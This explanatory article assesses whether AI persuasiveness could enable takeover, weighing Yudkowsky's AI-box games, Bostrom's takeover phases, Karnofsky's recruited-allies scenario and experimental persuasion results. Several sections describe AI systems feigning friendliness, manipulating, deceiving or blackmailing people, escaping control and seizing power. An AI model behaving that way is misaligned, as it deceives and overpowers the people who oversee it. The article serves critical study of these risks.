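# The argument from persuasion to takeover: does skill at changing minds show that an AI could seize control?

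## What is the argument from persuasion to takeover, and who makes it?

In AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, the argument from persuasion to takeover is that an AI system could gain control of a society by talking to the people who run it. The simplest version starts from the premise that AI is already more persuasive than people and will get better. It adds that people control everything else, including armies, banks, power stations and the data centres on which the AI runs, and concludes that a persuasive enough AI could control all of these through them.

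The opening claim has good experimental support. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive in conversation than championship debaters and professional canvassers. Writers were already defending versions of the later steps in 2002, when no machine could hold a decent conversation. A few think persuasion would be nearly enough for a takeover by itself. Most treat it as one part of a takeover that also involves hacking, money, research or weapons, so a finding about persuasion bears only on that part of their argument.

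### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and trade

A neighbour who wants to borrow your car for the afternoon could get it in four ways. She could explain that the buses are on strike and that she will be back by six. This is persuasion, which means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. She could invent a sick mother, which is manipulation, because it works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. She could threaten to tell your employer about your drinking, which is coercion, and can succeed even if you still think lending her the car is a bad idea. Or she could offer you forty pounds, which is trade. The result is the same in all four cases, which may be why discussions of AI risk so often fail to distinguish them.

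Writers disagree about whether persuasion includes deception. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, which excludes deception. Others count lying as one of the main ways to persuade. An AI that took control by tricking people, rather than by convincing them openly, would therefore have done so by persuasion only under the broader definition.

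The line between persuasion and trade is also blurry. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to choose an action that really is in their interest and show them true evidence that it is. Binder compares the persuader to a market maker, a firm that buys and sells shares, earns the difference between the two prices, and leaves both its customers better off. An AI could be far better than any human at spotting actions that benefit both the other person and itself, and Binder treats this honest method as a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could become. But permanently giving up control is rarely in anyone's interest, so an AI that relied on this method would have to gain control through smaller bargains, each reasonable for the person who accepted it.

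Superhuman persuasion means persuasive ability clearly above that of the best human persuaders. Anyone using the term needs to specify a task and a measure, because a system could beat every human at shifting opinions in a ten-minute text chat and still be a poor negotiator.

Takeover means that an AI system gains control over people or institutions and humans cannot reverse it. A chatbot that swung an election would do serious harm, but this would not be a takeover, because voters could remove the winner at the next election. Takeover does not require robots. If an AI persuaded enough people to serve its aims, every soldier, engineer and official involved might be human, and an onlooker would see one group of humans defeating the others. It would still be a takeover if the AI had set the aims and nobody could undo the result.

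### The AI-box games

In the oldest well-known version of the argument, the AI has to persuade only one person. People who discussed the dangers of AI around 2000 often proposed keeping a powerful system in a sealed computer, connected to the outside only by a text link to its makers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to treat AI as a threat to human survival, replied that a mind far above the human level would talk its keeper into opening the box. Some people told him they could not imagine any words persuading them to do that. He offered to role-play the scenario, with himself as the AI and the doubter as the "gatekeeper".

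A later player's account, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, summarizes the rules. The two players converse by text for two hours, and the gatekeeper has to keep talking throughout. The AI player may not use real bribes or threats, though threats inside the fiction are allowed. The gatekeeper has to let the AI out knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking them into typing the words of release does not count.

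Yudkowsky (2008) reported in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he won the first two games, played in 2002 for $10 and $20. After people began to offer him stakes in the thousands, he played three more, won one and lost two, and then stopped. Neither side has published the conversations. The rules required secrecy because, Yudkowsky explained, anyone who read a transcript could say that they would have handled it differently. His only hint about the method was that there had been "no super-clever special trick".

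Yudkowsky won three of the five games, a striking record for a human with only a keyboard. Taken at face value, it supports the argument that a much cleverer machine should do more reliably what a clever person can do some of the time. But without transcripts, nobody can tell whether the gatekeepers were moved by something that would also work on a guard at a real laboratory or by something that works only in a game, such as the thought that a win for the AI would publicize the danger. Yudkowsky won both games played for low stakes but lost two of the three played for high stakes, and the one gatekeeper who gave in at high stakes reported being indifferent to the money and curious about the methods. Five games are far too few to establish a pattern, and Yudkowsky himself has called the results anecdotal. Still, they hint that resistance rises with the stakes, which would count against the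 argument because a real guard would have a great deal to lose.

The set-up also favours the AI player in one respect, because the gatekeeper alone can open the box and may not consult a colleague. Yudkowsky suggested a committee of gatekeepers as a variant for others to try, which is closer to how most organisations guard anything important. The game also ends at release, so it doesn't test what the AI does next, which would depend on other abilities or other people.

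### Bostrom's superpowers

What comes after release is the subject of *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its sixth chapter lists the abilities that would matter most to an AI seeking control of the world. Bostrom calls them superpowers, and the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* sums up what each would be for:

| Superpower | What the AI would use it for |
|---|---|
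| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

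Bostrom's takeover story has four phases. First, researchers build an early system that becomes more and more useful for improving itself. Second, the system does most of the improving, its abilities increase rapidly, and it perhaps acquires whichever superpowers it still lacked. Third, it prepares in secret by working out a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly, and escaping human control if it has to. Fourth, it acts openly, perhaps by killing the humans at the outset so that nobody can oppose it.

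Social manipulation matters most in the secret phase, when the AI uses it to gain time, freedom and helpers. By the open phase, the AI no longer needs anyone's agreement. Bostrom also allows that an AI could use one superpower to develop another, so an AI with strong research skills might build social skills for itself. The reverse looks harder, because an AI that was brilliant at persuasion but mediocre at everything else would have to find capable researchers, persuade them to work for it, and then wait for them to finish.

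Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world's civilisation. For social manipulation, that means outdoing every government, party, church, advertiser and family together, along with any other AI systems that are trying to influence the same people. The experiments that show AI ahead of humans compare one system with one expert at a time. An AI could beat every living debater one on one and still fall far short of Bostrom's threshold.

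Critics have attacked the list from two sides. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain size that separates humans from other apes and the enormous power that followed. Davis answered that a much larger earlier increase, over the long evolution leading up to humans, had brought no such power. One can likewise ask how much power each further gain in persuasive skill would bring.

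*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, disputes the idea that one kind of intelligence would yield all six superpowers. It argues that Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean three different things: competence at nearly all human mental tasks, a single quantity rather like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. Only the broadest meaning implies that a superintelligent system would be good at manipulating people, and it does so more or less by definition. A superb planner might have no gift for language. Part of this is now out of date, since language models learned to converse well from human text without first becoming superb planners. The underlying point still holds, but it now applies in reverse. If a system can have one of these abilities without the others, one that persuades people in experiments need not be any good at the strategy, hacking or research that Bostrom's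 story also requires.

### Recruiting allies, and Altman's prediction

Holden Karnofsky, who spent much of his career directing charitable money before turning to AI risk, wanted an argument that didn't depend on AIs having superpowers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022, he assumed that AIs would have roughly human abilities but that there would be a great many copies of them. He calculated from estimates of training and running costs that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google. He set aside the question of why AIs would turn on humans and asked only whether they would win if they did.

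Humans can switch off the servers that the copies run on, so Karnofsky argues that the AIs would need a safe base, with property and computers that nobody would shut down. To get one, they could recruit human allies by manipulation, deception, blackmail, or sincere promises of good treatment once the AIs were in charge. The allies would rent the servers and buy the land in their own names. From this base the AIs could earn money, develop weapons, build robots and break into other people's computer systems.

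By the definitions above, only some of this recruiting is strictly persuasion, since blackmail is coercion and a sincere promise of later reward is trade. Recruiting is also only one of the ways Karnofsky gives for the AIs to get their base. They might instead exploit security holes to fool the company that runs them, or already be operating military equipment because humans had put them in charge of it. By "defeat" he explicitly means that humans "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", not subtly manipulated. In this version the AIs need only ordinary powers of persuasion, because they need only some helpers and have hundreds of millions of copies to ask a lot of people.

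In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would surpass humans at persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that strange things might follow. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reproduces the post beside one from October 2026 in which Elon Musk predicted that super-persuasive AIs would overwhelm many people, possibly including himself. Altman did not mention takeover, but his prediction matters to the argument because of its timing. In Bostrom's story, skill at manipulation is one result of an intelligence already far beyond ours. If Altman is right, that skill arrives earlier, while AI still depends on people for nearly everything. Tadepalli is sceptical that persuasive AI has had much effect outside experiments, but describes the resulting worry that an AI unable to do much in the world by itself might still talk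 people into doing things for it.

### Linch's five-step case

The most developed recent version comes from Linch, who writes under that single name for the research organisation Forethought. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, published in December, sets out the basic case in five steps, which run roughly like this:

1. AI manipulation and social influence are already well within the human range.
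2. They can go significantly beyond the human peak, and are reasonably likely to do so in the near future.
3. Many of the earliest and likeliest routes to AI takeover have superhuman manipulation as a key capability.
4. Persuasion at or above the human peak could be catastrophic even without a direct takeover. It could fill people with false beliefs just when they have to manage the arrival of superhuman AI, or fix in place preferences that they would have dropped after better reflection.
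5. People should therefore do significantly more to reduce and counteract the effects of superhuman manipulation.

The first three steps make up the takeover argument. The fourth doesn't depend on the third, so a reader can reject the takeover argument and still agree with Linch about what to do. The third step is also weaker than the simple argument at the start of this section, because persuasion could be "key" to "many" routes without being sufficient for any of them or key to them all.

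A lot depends on Linch's very broad definition of persuasion as "directed manipulation and social influence". It includes lying, emotional pressure, and selecting true facts to mislead. It also includes attempts to work on people's feelings, attention or sense of who they are without changing any belief, and flattery that training has built into a model without anyone, including the model, planning it. Changing what people expect of one another counts too. For example, a general who comes to believe that all the other generals support a coup has a reason to join, and if enough of them believe it, it becomes true. An earlier article, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), also counted building relationships and discovering new ideologies and religions. Linch excludes *unskilled* coercion, such as a robot pointing a gun at you, and unskilled payment. The word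 "unskilled" seems to leave room for clever blackmail or skilled dealmaking.

Such a wide definition makes the third step easier to believe. It is hard to think of a coup, a revolution or a corporate power struggle in which social influence, defined this way, played no key part. But the definition also makes the first two steps harder to support, because the experiments measure only a small part of what it covers, mainly changes of opinion after one text conversation. Someone who accepted step one because of those experiments and step three because of the definition would be using "social influence" in two different senses. Readers who know only the headline results could easily make this mistake. Linch avoids it, and rates current AI clearly lower in the real world than in the laboratory because the experiments measure so little.

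Linch added a further doubt to the December article, most of which was written before November 2026. That month METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment of how fast AI was accelerating research at the AI company Anthropic. After reading it and several commentaries on it, Linch now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before fully automated AI research, and leans towards a pause in AI development as the greater priority. This small revision matters a lot to the argument because it moves away from Altman's order of events and back towards Bostrom's, in which research ability comes first and produces social skill, among other things. An AI that could already do all the research needed to improve itself would have other routes to power, so persuading people would be less of a bottleneck.

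### Enough by itself, or one tool among several?

Bostrom, Karnofsky and Linch all treat persuasion as a tool that works alongside others, though Linch ranks it much higher than the other two do. Yudkowsky claims that persuasion is enough for an AI to get out of the box, but his claim doesn't extend to takeover.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* offers a variant that requires less rhetorical skill than any of these. A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ from those its makers intended. On this view, people will have every incentive to believe such an AI because most of its advice will be good, so it will not be like a salesman working on a reluctant customer. The difficulty will be noticing the occasional piece of advice that is off and caring enough to follow it up. The AI persuades through its record of being right, which a talent for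 argument cannot replace. An experiment with strangers in a single chat could therefore understate the influence of an adviser whom people have relied on for years.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* comes closest to claiming that persuasion would suffice. It argues that existing political and economic systems would not withstand a superintelligence, even one denied faster paths to power such as research into self-replicating nanotechnology. This is because humans have weaknesses that even existing AI seems unusually good at exploiting, and because the leading AI developers could give vast leverage to any power-seeking entity that controlled them. Persuasion therefore suffices in this argument because power is already concentrated in a few places where a persuader can reach it. A note to the essay is more cautious about timing. Persuading other people has long affected human reproductive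 success, which is a reason to suspect that evolution has already made humans rather good at it and that a machine will not surpass the best of them soon.

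## What would have to be true for the conclusion to follow?

The simple version of the argument goes straight from AI's skill at persuasion to control of everything that people control. Several other claims have to hold in between, and setting them out one by one makes it easier to see which of them the experiments support. A full version needs six premises:

1. AI systems out-persuade people at the tasks that researchers have tested.
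2. The skill extends to other tasks, and goes far enough to win over people who have good reason to refuse.
3. People whose minds have changed take costly action and keep it up.
4. The AI reaches the people it needs, despite rival persuaders and public warnings.
5. What those people do adds up to control before anyone else can stop it.
6. The AI aims at takeover.

Together these premises imply that an AI would take over by persuasion. Someone who claims only that an AI *could* do so needs just the first five, because the sixth is about what the AI would try to do. Writers who treat persuasion as one tool among several can also relax the fifth, since the actions need only add up to control when combined with hacking, money or weapons. But their conclusion then depends partly on those other abilities, which persuasion experiments don't measure.

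The first premise could easily be true and the conclusion false. An AI might win every ten-minute argument about rent control but fail to persuade a bank clerk to release a payment. It might convince thousands of people that they ought to strike, but nearly all of them might still go to work on the day of the strike. It might be able to win over a defence minister but never get past the minister's private secretary. Or it might persuade ten thousand people to do it small favours that didn't give it control of anything, and one of them might then call the police.

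The championship debaters whom AI beat in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were better at arguing than almost everyone alive, but that skill has not given championship debaters control of the world. An AI has advantages that they lack, such as the ability to talk to millions of people at once, but an argument that relies on those advantages depends on the fourth premise rather than the first.

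Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, tests the wider argument for AI catastrophe by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations can do things that no individual could, and they pursue goals that most people don't especially share, so the same reasoning seems to show that they will destroy us. They do cause problems, but other organised groups mostly keep them under control. Defenders can reply that corporations are made of humans, who restrain them from inside, but Grace argues that the argument then has to mention this difference. The substitution works for persuasion too. A large advertiser reaches and influences far more people than any individual can, but we don't conclude from this alone that it could seize the country.

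### How "persuasive" changes its meaning

The argument's main logical fault is that "persuasive" means one thing in the experiments and another in the conclusion. Experimenters typically ask people how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, and compare those who have talked with an AI with a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the control group averages 50 and the others average 58, so the AI's effect is eight points. Everyone may have moved by eight points, or one person in ten may have moved by eighty while the rest stayed where they were, but in both cases the people who moved only had to give a different number.

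In the takeover story, "persuasive" means able to get anyone to do anything. The argument then runs like this:

- AI is more persuasive than any human.
- Anything more persuasive than any human could get people to hand over whatever they control.
- So AI could get people to hand over whatever they control.

The first premise is plausible if "more persuasive" means shifting people's views by eight points when a human expert shifts them by five. The second premise is plausible only if the phrase means something close to mastery over other people. No single meaning makes both premises plausible, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

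The argument also confuses a ranking with a level of ability. An AI could be more persuasive than any human and still not be persuasive enough to seize control.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, describes this kind of mistake in general terms in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). "A implies B" and "B implies C" both seem obvious, so the writer concludes that A implies C, but B means something different in each premise. MIRI agrees that a lot of "low-grade futurism" works like this but knows of no case where Bostrom does it. That seems fair as far as persuasion goes, because Bostrom says his story requires more social skill than the rest of civilisation has put together. Anyone who cites a shift of a few points on an opinion scale as evidence that an AI is close to that level is making the mistake.

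In some persuasion tests, people are asked to act, but not to do much. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss one set of persuasion tests in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). In some of these, people were asked only whether they believed a claim after talking with the AI. In others, they were asked to donate their £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity without an AI's help. The researchers who ran the tests said openly that they were measuring what the model could do, not running a social science experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that readers draw conclusions about safety from such results anyway.

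They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. An AI that beats debaters at changing opinions has not refuted this, because changing your opinion on a policy rarely harms your interests. But the prediction also covers less than it seems to, because Binder's honest persuader looks for actions that benefit both sides and so never has to ask anyone to act against their interests. An AI that deceives people about where their interests lie also never has to ask them to do anything they would recognize as against those interests.

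Defenders can reply that skill at one task is still some evidence of skill at others. MIRI points out that among humans, a better working memory helps with nearly every demanding mental task, and the abilities that let people build submarines also let them build particle accelerators. But *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI may not follow the human pattern. It warns that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad abilities, and that a silly mistake on an easy task doesn't show that a system lacks them. So a good result in a debate doesn't prove that an AI can manipulate everyone, nor does a chatbot getting caught in an obvious lie prove that AI will never manipulate anyone.

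A writer can also avoid supplying the missing premises by defining the AI as already having the ability. James Fodor, a critic of takeover scenarios, objects that many of them do this. The AI by definition surpasses humans at practically everything, so it can manipulate large numbers of people when the plot requires it, without any explanation of why social skill should come with skill at solving problems or how the AI would acquire it. Humans learn social skill through years of dealing with other people, and many clever people never become very good at it.

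Language models have since learned a good deal of this from human text, but the logical point still holds. If we define a master burglar as someone who can open any lock, it follows that a master burglar could open yours, but not that one exists. Likewise, a story about an AI with unlimited powers of manipulation describes what would happen if there were one, but someone still has to show that a real system has those powers or soon will.

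### The cat in the carrier

Even an AI that was intellectually brilliant in every way might not be able to make people do things. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, illustrated this in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he published on his site, Idle Words. In his example, Stephen Hawking wants to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking can model the cat's behaviour, and could spend his whole career studying what motivates cats, but he can't talk the cat into the carrier if it doesn't want to go. Cegłowski expects some listeners to find the example unfair because Hawking cannot move, but he answers that an AI on a server would also start out unable to move, and would also have to talk to get what it wanted.

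He then replaces Hawking with Einstein, whom he describes as burly. Einstein might succeed by grabbing the cat, but his physics wouldn't help. Numbers and technology don't guarantee success either. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill the local emus, but the birds scattered and the soldiers failed.

MIRI replies that an AI with an internet connection doesn't need a body. It can trade shares, send emails, rent computers and hire staff, and it could pay someone to put a cat in a carrier. It is also easier "to persuade (or hire, blackmail, etc.)" a person than a cat through a text channel, because people cooperate and act on abstract ideas and long chains of reasoning. MIRI adds that a cleverer opponent tends to win in the long run. For example, people once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control.

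This is a good answer to the cat example, because Hawking fails with a cat that doesn't understand arguments, wages or promises, and human beings understand all of these. But people could be easier to persuade than a cat and still be hard to persuade, and MIRI doesn't say how much easier they would be. Its examples also mix persuasion with trade and coercion. For instance, an AI with money could hire a cat-catcher without being especially persuasive.

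Another part of Cegłowski's talk is a stronger objection to the argument. He describes himself as "an incredibly persuadable person" who used to listen to late-night radio about UFOs while driving home and sometimes pulled over, convinced that one was about to abduct him. He borrows a remedy from the blogger Scott Alexander, who found every crackpot history he read convincing until he read the next one. Because the histories contradicted each other, Alexander concluded that he should not trust his own feeling of being convinced. Cegłowski imagines visitors in funny robes who argue that a UFO is coming. You can find no flaw in their argument and still not join them, because everything about them suggests a cult.

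This matters to the third premise because it describes someone who loses the argument completely and still doesn't act on it. But this defence works only if something warns the person to be suspicious, and the trusted adviser in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives no warning sign. Other sources even seem to confirm its lies, because they also rely on the AI.

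The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that gains in intelligence bring matching gains in power. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), he asks whether a superintelligence would be to us as a human is to a mouse or as an elephant is to a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but do not control them. He accuses Bostrom of assuming that great intelligence brings "virtual omnipotence", including enough social skill to outwit eight billion people who don't want to be enslaved. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* objects that Bostrom never claims omnipotence. He doesn't need to, since an AI could take over without being omnipotent. But Davis's question still needs an answer, because even a much weaker claim about what intelligence can do requires some reason to think that the AI would win.

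### Capability and power

These animal stories depend on a distinction Narayanan and Kapoor draw between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern humans are biologically very similar to their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Grace makes a similar comparison between Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's power comes from the society he lives in. If an AI's power came from society too, it would depend on what people allowed the AI to own, sign, earn and run.

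Narayanan and Kapoor describe the usual fear in two steps. Growing capability leads to growing power, which leads to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence generally doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but want to prevent the first step by limiting the power of capable systems. Their methods include audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the security principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its job requires. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their September 2025 restatement of the thesis, describes a long causal chain from gains in capability to effects on society, in which the benefits and risks come when people deploy the systems.

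Least privilege offers some protection against a persuasive AI, because even a very eloquent one cannot talk a clerk into moving money that the clerk has no authority to move. But people decide who has which privileges, and the AI might persuade them to change those decisions. A system that was very good at persuasion might talk a laboratory's director into giving it access, which skill at chemistry alone would not achieve. Persuasion is therefore harder to separate from power than almost any other capability. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to recognise this when they say that control will be much easier if AI doesn't greatly surpass humans who use AI, "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern".

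Grace describes a world in which persuasion is the weak point in this way. Its AIs own nothing, cannot vote, receive no pay and are widely distrusted, so they gain little power. But they are very persuasive and nobody can silence them, so there is a constant risk that people will be moved by their claims to be an oppressed minority and hand them power. The main safeguard is that people widely understand what the AIs want. In this world the first two premises hold, but the fourth fails because the public has been warned.

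Evidence about humans also suggests that persuasion should be considered separately from intelligence. Grace cites figures on which people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, an advantage far too small to give them control over the world. But Grace also notes that many people who become hugely successful through mental ability are writers, actors and comedians, who use it to impress an audience. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, less often become very rich and famous. So the weak link between intelligence and power in humans doesn't show that the link between persuasion and power is equally weak.

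### Would the AI want to take over?

The sixth premise has a large literature. In a persuasion experiment the researchers choose what the AI argues for, so a good result is not evidence of what it would pursue if left to itself. The usual reason for expecting an AI to seek control is that power helps with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Some researchers have tried to prove theorems supporting this idea. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad sets out five challenges to these theorems and shows how the challenges arise in two of the models.

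Grace accepts that power is useful. World domination would even help a little with finding a good romance, but nobody looking for one considers it, because it is "super duper duper expensive and hard". Taking over may be easier for an AI, but for the argument to work, it would have to be so much easier that it becomes the AI's best plan. An AI that cares only about the near future, like a player absorbed in a timed chess game, would have even less reason to try. Cegłowski describes a former roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay around playing World of Warcraft. He suggests that a similarly unambitious AI might use its "hyperpersuasion" to get people to bring it brownies.

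MIRI answers that companies make money from systems that solve more problems faster, not from idle ones, so developers would have to make an AI lazy on purpose. Davis is more hopeful because a master manipulator would need a good understanding of what people consider moral, and he finds it hard to see why getting it to follow that morality should then be difficult. But confidence tricksters also understand other people's morals, and they use that understanding to choose their victims. An AI could also get its aim from outsiders. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* mentions foreign states that might tamper with a model's training to give it secret loyalties. If such a state kept control of the AI, humans would be seizing power, not the AI.

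### Multiplying the premises

Since all six premises have to be true, the probability of the whole argument is the product of their probabilities, as long as each one assumes that the earlier ones hold:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × … × P(6, given 1 to 5)

Suppose that each of the six premises has a probability of 0.8 given the earlier ones. The probability that all six are true is then about 0.26, so the conclusion is probably false even though each premise seems likely. At 0.5 each, the result is about 0.016, and at 0.95 each it is about 0.74. None of these is an estimate of the real risk. The first premise, for instance, already has good experimental support, and treating it as certain raises the 0.26 to 0.33. Even 0.016 would be a high probability for an event that nobody could reverse.

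Yudkowsky thinks nobody should reason this way. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages, from "Free-for-all" to "Endgame", and gave Trump a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 74%. The reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that Silver's low starting figure may have been reasonable. His mistake was to keep the later stages at 50% even if Trump passed the first four.

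Yudkowsky identifies three errors that usually occur together, and a careless user of the six premises could make all of them. The first is judging a premise without assuming that the earlier ones are true. If an AI could win over people with good reason to refuse, action that required sacrifice would be much less surprising, so someone who lowered the probability of both premises because of the same doubt would be counting that doubt twice. The second is treating a premise as necessary when there are ways round it. The third is preferring middling probabilities, which lets anyone make almost anything look improbable by listing enough premises, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more.

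Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of the chances that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He says that he wanted cryonics to work, chose in advance the probability at which he would sign up, and would have signed up if the model's estimate had been high enough. He argues that when people have little to go on, listing the steps makes them think about each one. Kaufman seems right about this. The errors Yudkowsky describes are in the numbers, and the formula gives the right answer if the numbers are right.

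### When the premises rise together

Failing to condition properly can make a large difference. Suppose two futures are equally likely. If AI influence turns out to be strong, each of the six premises has a 0.9 chance of being true, and if it turns out to be weak, each has a 0.1 chance. Within each future the premises are independent. Someone who doesn't know which future is coming should give each premise, taken alone, a probability of 0.5, and multiplying those gives 0.016. But the true probability that all six hold is half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.1⁶, or about 0.27, which is 17 times as high. The formula gives the same answer when used correctly, because each premise that comes true is evidence for the strong future. The probabilities to multiply are therefore 0.5, then 0.82, then about 0.9 for each of the rest.

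There are reasons to think that the real premises are linked like this. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that as AIs become more capable, their advice becomes more useful, so more officials consult them and have more reason to believe them. The same systems increasingly decide which objections those officials see. Officials who distrust the AI work more slowly and may lose out to those who trust it. A single improvement in capability could therefore make an AI more likely to persuade people, reach them and escape correction. The AI also wouldn't need extreme powers of persuasion. It would have to convince a politician that a longtime adviser was disloyal, which is easier than convincing someone of an obvious falsehood.

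*Risks from AI persuasion* describes another common cause, the time people spend talking with AIs. According to the paper, short conversations with strangers probably don't often change how people act in important matters, since evolution should have made us resistant to that. But friends and partners probably influence us far more, and human persuaders can spend only so many hours on each person. If people spent much of their lives talking with AIs, the AIs could have a very large effect without being superhuman at persuasion.

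The truth of the second premise could also make the fourth and fifth less likely. The case for the trusted adviser deliberately assumes that nobody takes precautions and that different AIs may collude. In practice, a frighteningly persuasive system might provoke more warnings and restrictions than a mildly persuasive one, and people could use rival AIs to check what it said. Grace imagines that much better advertisements would soon meet much better resistance, and that incredible virtual prosecutors would face incredible virtual defence lawyers.

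### Adding up the routes

Defenders also point out that only one of an AI's routes to control has to work. It might win over the staff of the laboratory that built it, a head of government or a mass movement. If there are three independent routes and each has a 0.1 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27.

These routes are unlikely to be independent, since all three require the AI to be persuasive enough and to want control. If there is a 0.2 chance that both are true, and each route then has an independent 0.5 chance of working, each route still has a 0.1 chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 0.175. Routes that rely on hacking or weapons alone don't belong in the sum, because they make takeover more likely without supporting the claim that persuasion would bring it about.

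Adding routes can also lead to the opposite of Yudkowsky's fallacy, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out. People who dislike extreme numbers may give a far-fetched route a 5% chance when it deserves 1%. With twenty independent routes, that error raises the estimated chance that at least one works from 18% to 64%. A motivated pessimist can also keep adding routes to raise the estimate, much as a motivated sceptic can lower it by adding stages.

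Even people who admire each other's reasoning disagree about the inputs. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% or more. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of MIRI praises the report as clear and well-reasoned but calls the figure "much too low".

Without knowing how the premises are related, we can calculate only a range for the argument's probability. Six premises that each have a probability of 0.5 could all be true together with a probability anywhere from 0 to 0.5. If three routes to takeover each have a probability of 0.1, the probability that at least one succeeds is between 0.1 and 0.3. But the whole argument can never be more probable than its least likely premise, so a sceptic with strong evidence against one premise is in a better position than one with mild doubts about all six.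 If there were only a 2% chance that persuaded people could deliver control before others stopped them, persuasion would have at most a 2% chance of producing a takeover, however well AI did on everything else. For the same reason, a defender gains more from one route with good evidence at every step than from many routes that are merely conceivable.

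## How well do AI systems persuade in experiments, and does the skill carry over between tasks?

The first premise is that AI out-persuades people at the tasks researchers have tested. This is now hard to dispute for one task, changing a stranger's opinion about a policy in a short text chat. There is much less evidence that the skill extends to other tasks, and some evidence suggests that it doesn't.

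### The contest with human experts

The most demanding test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of a paper first released in June. Three of its four experiments measured political opinions, and the fourth measured donations to charity. The researchers recruited adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. Each participant's score was the average of their answers to three questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

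Software then paired each participant at random with an AI or a human persuader, without revealing which. The two took turns writing for at most ten exchanges, and the participant could leave after the second. The median conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. Participants then gave their scores again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic, so the researchers could subtract any change caused just by chatting with a machine and answering the same questions twice.

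Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI competed against four groups of people. The first group was 132 ordinary Prolific workers. The second was 87 of the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The third was 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a big international contest, including four world champions. The fourth was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public in their careers.

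The human persuaders, apart from the ordinary workers, had strong reasons to try hard. The best persuader in each group won £1,000, and the tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI. The debaters chose the ten policy positions, picking the ones they expected to argue best, and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

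| Human persuaders | How far they moved people, compared with the control group (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

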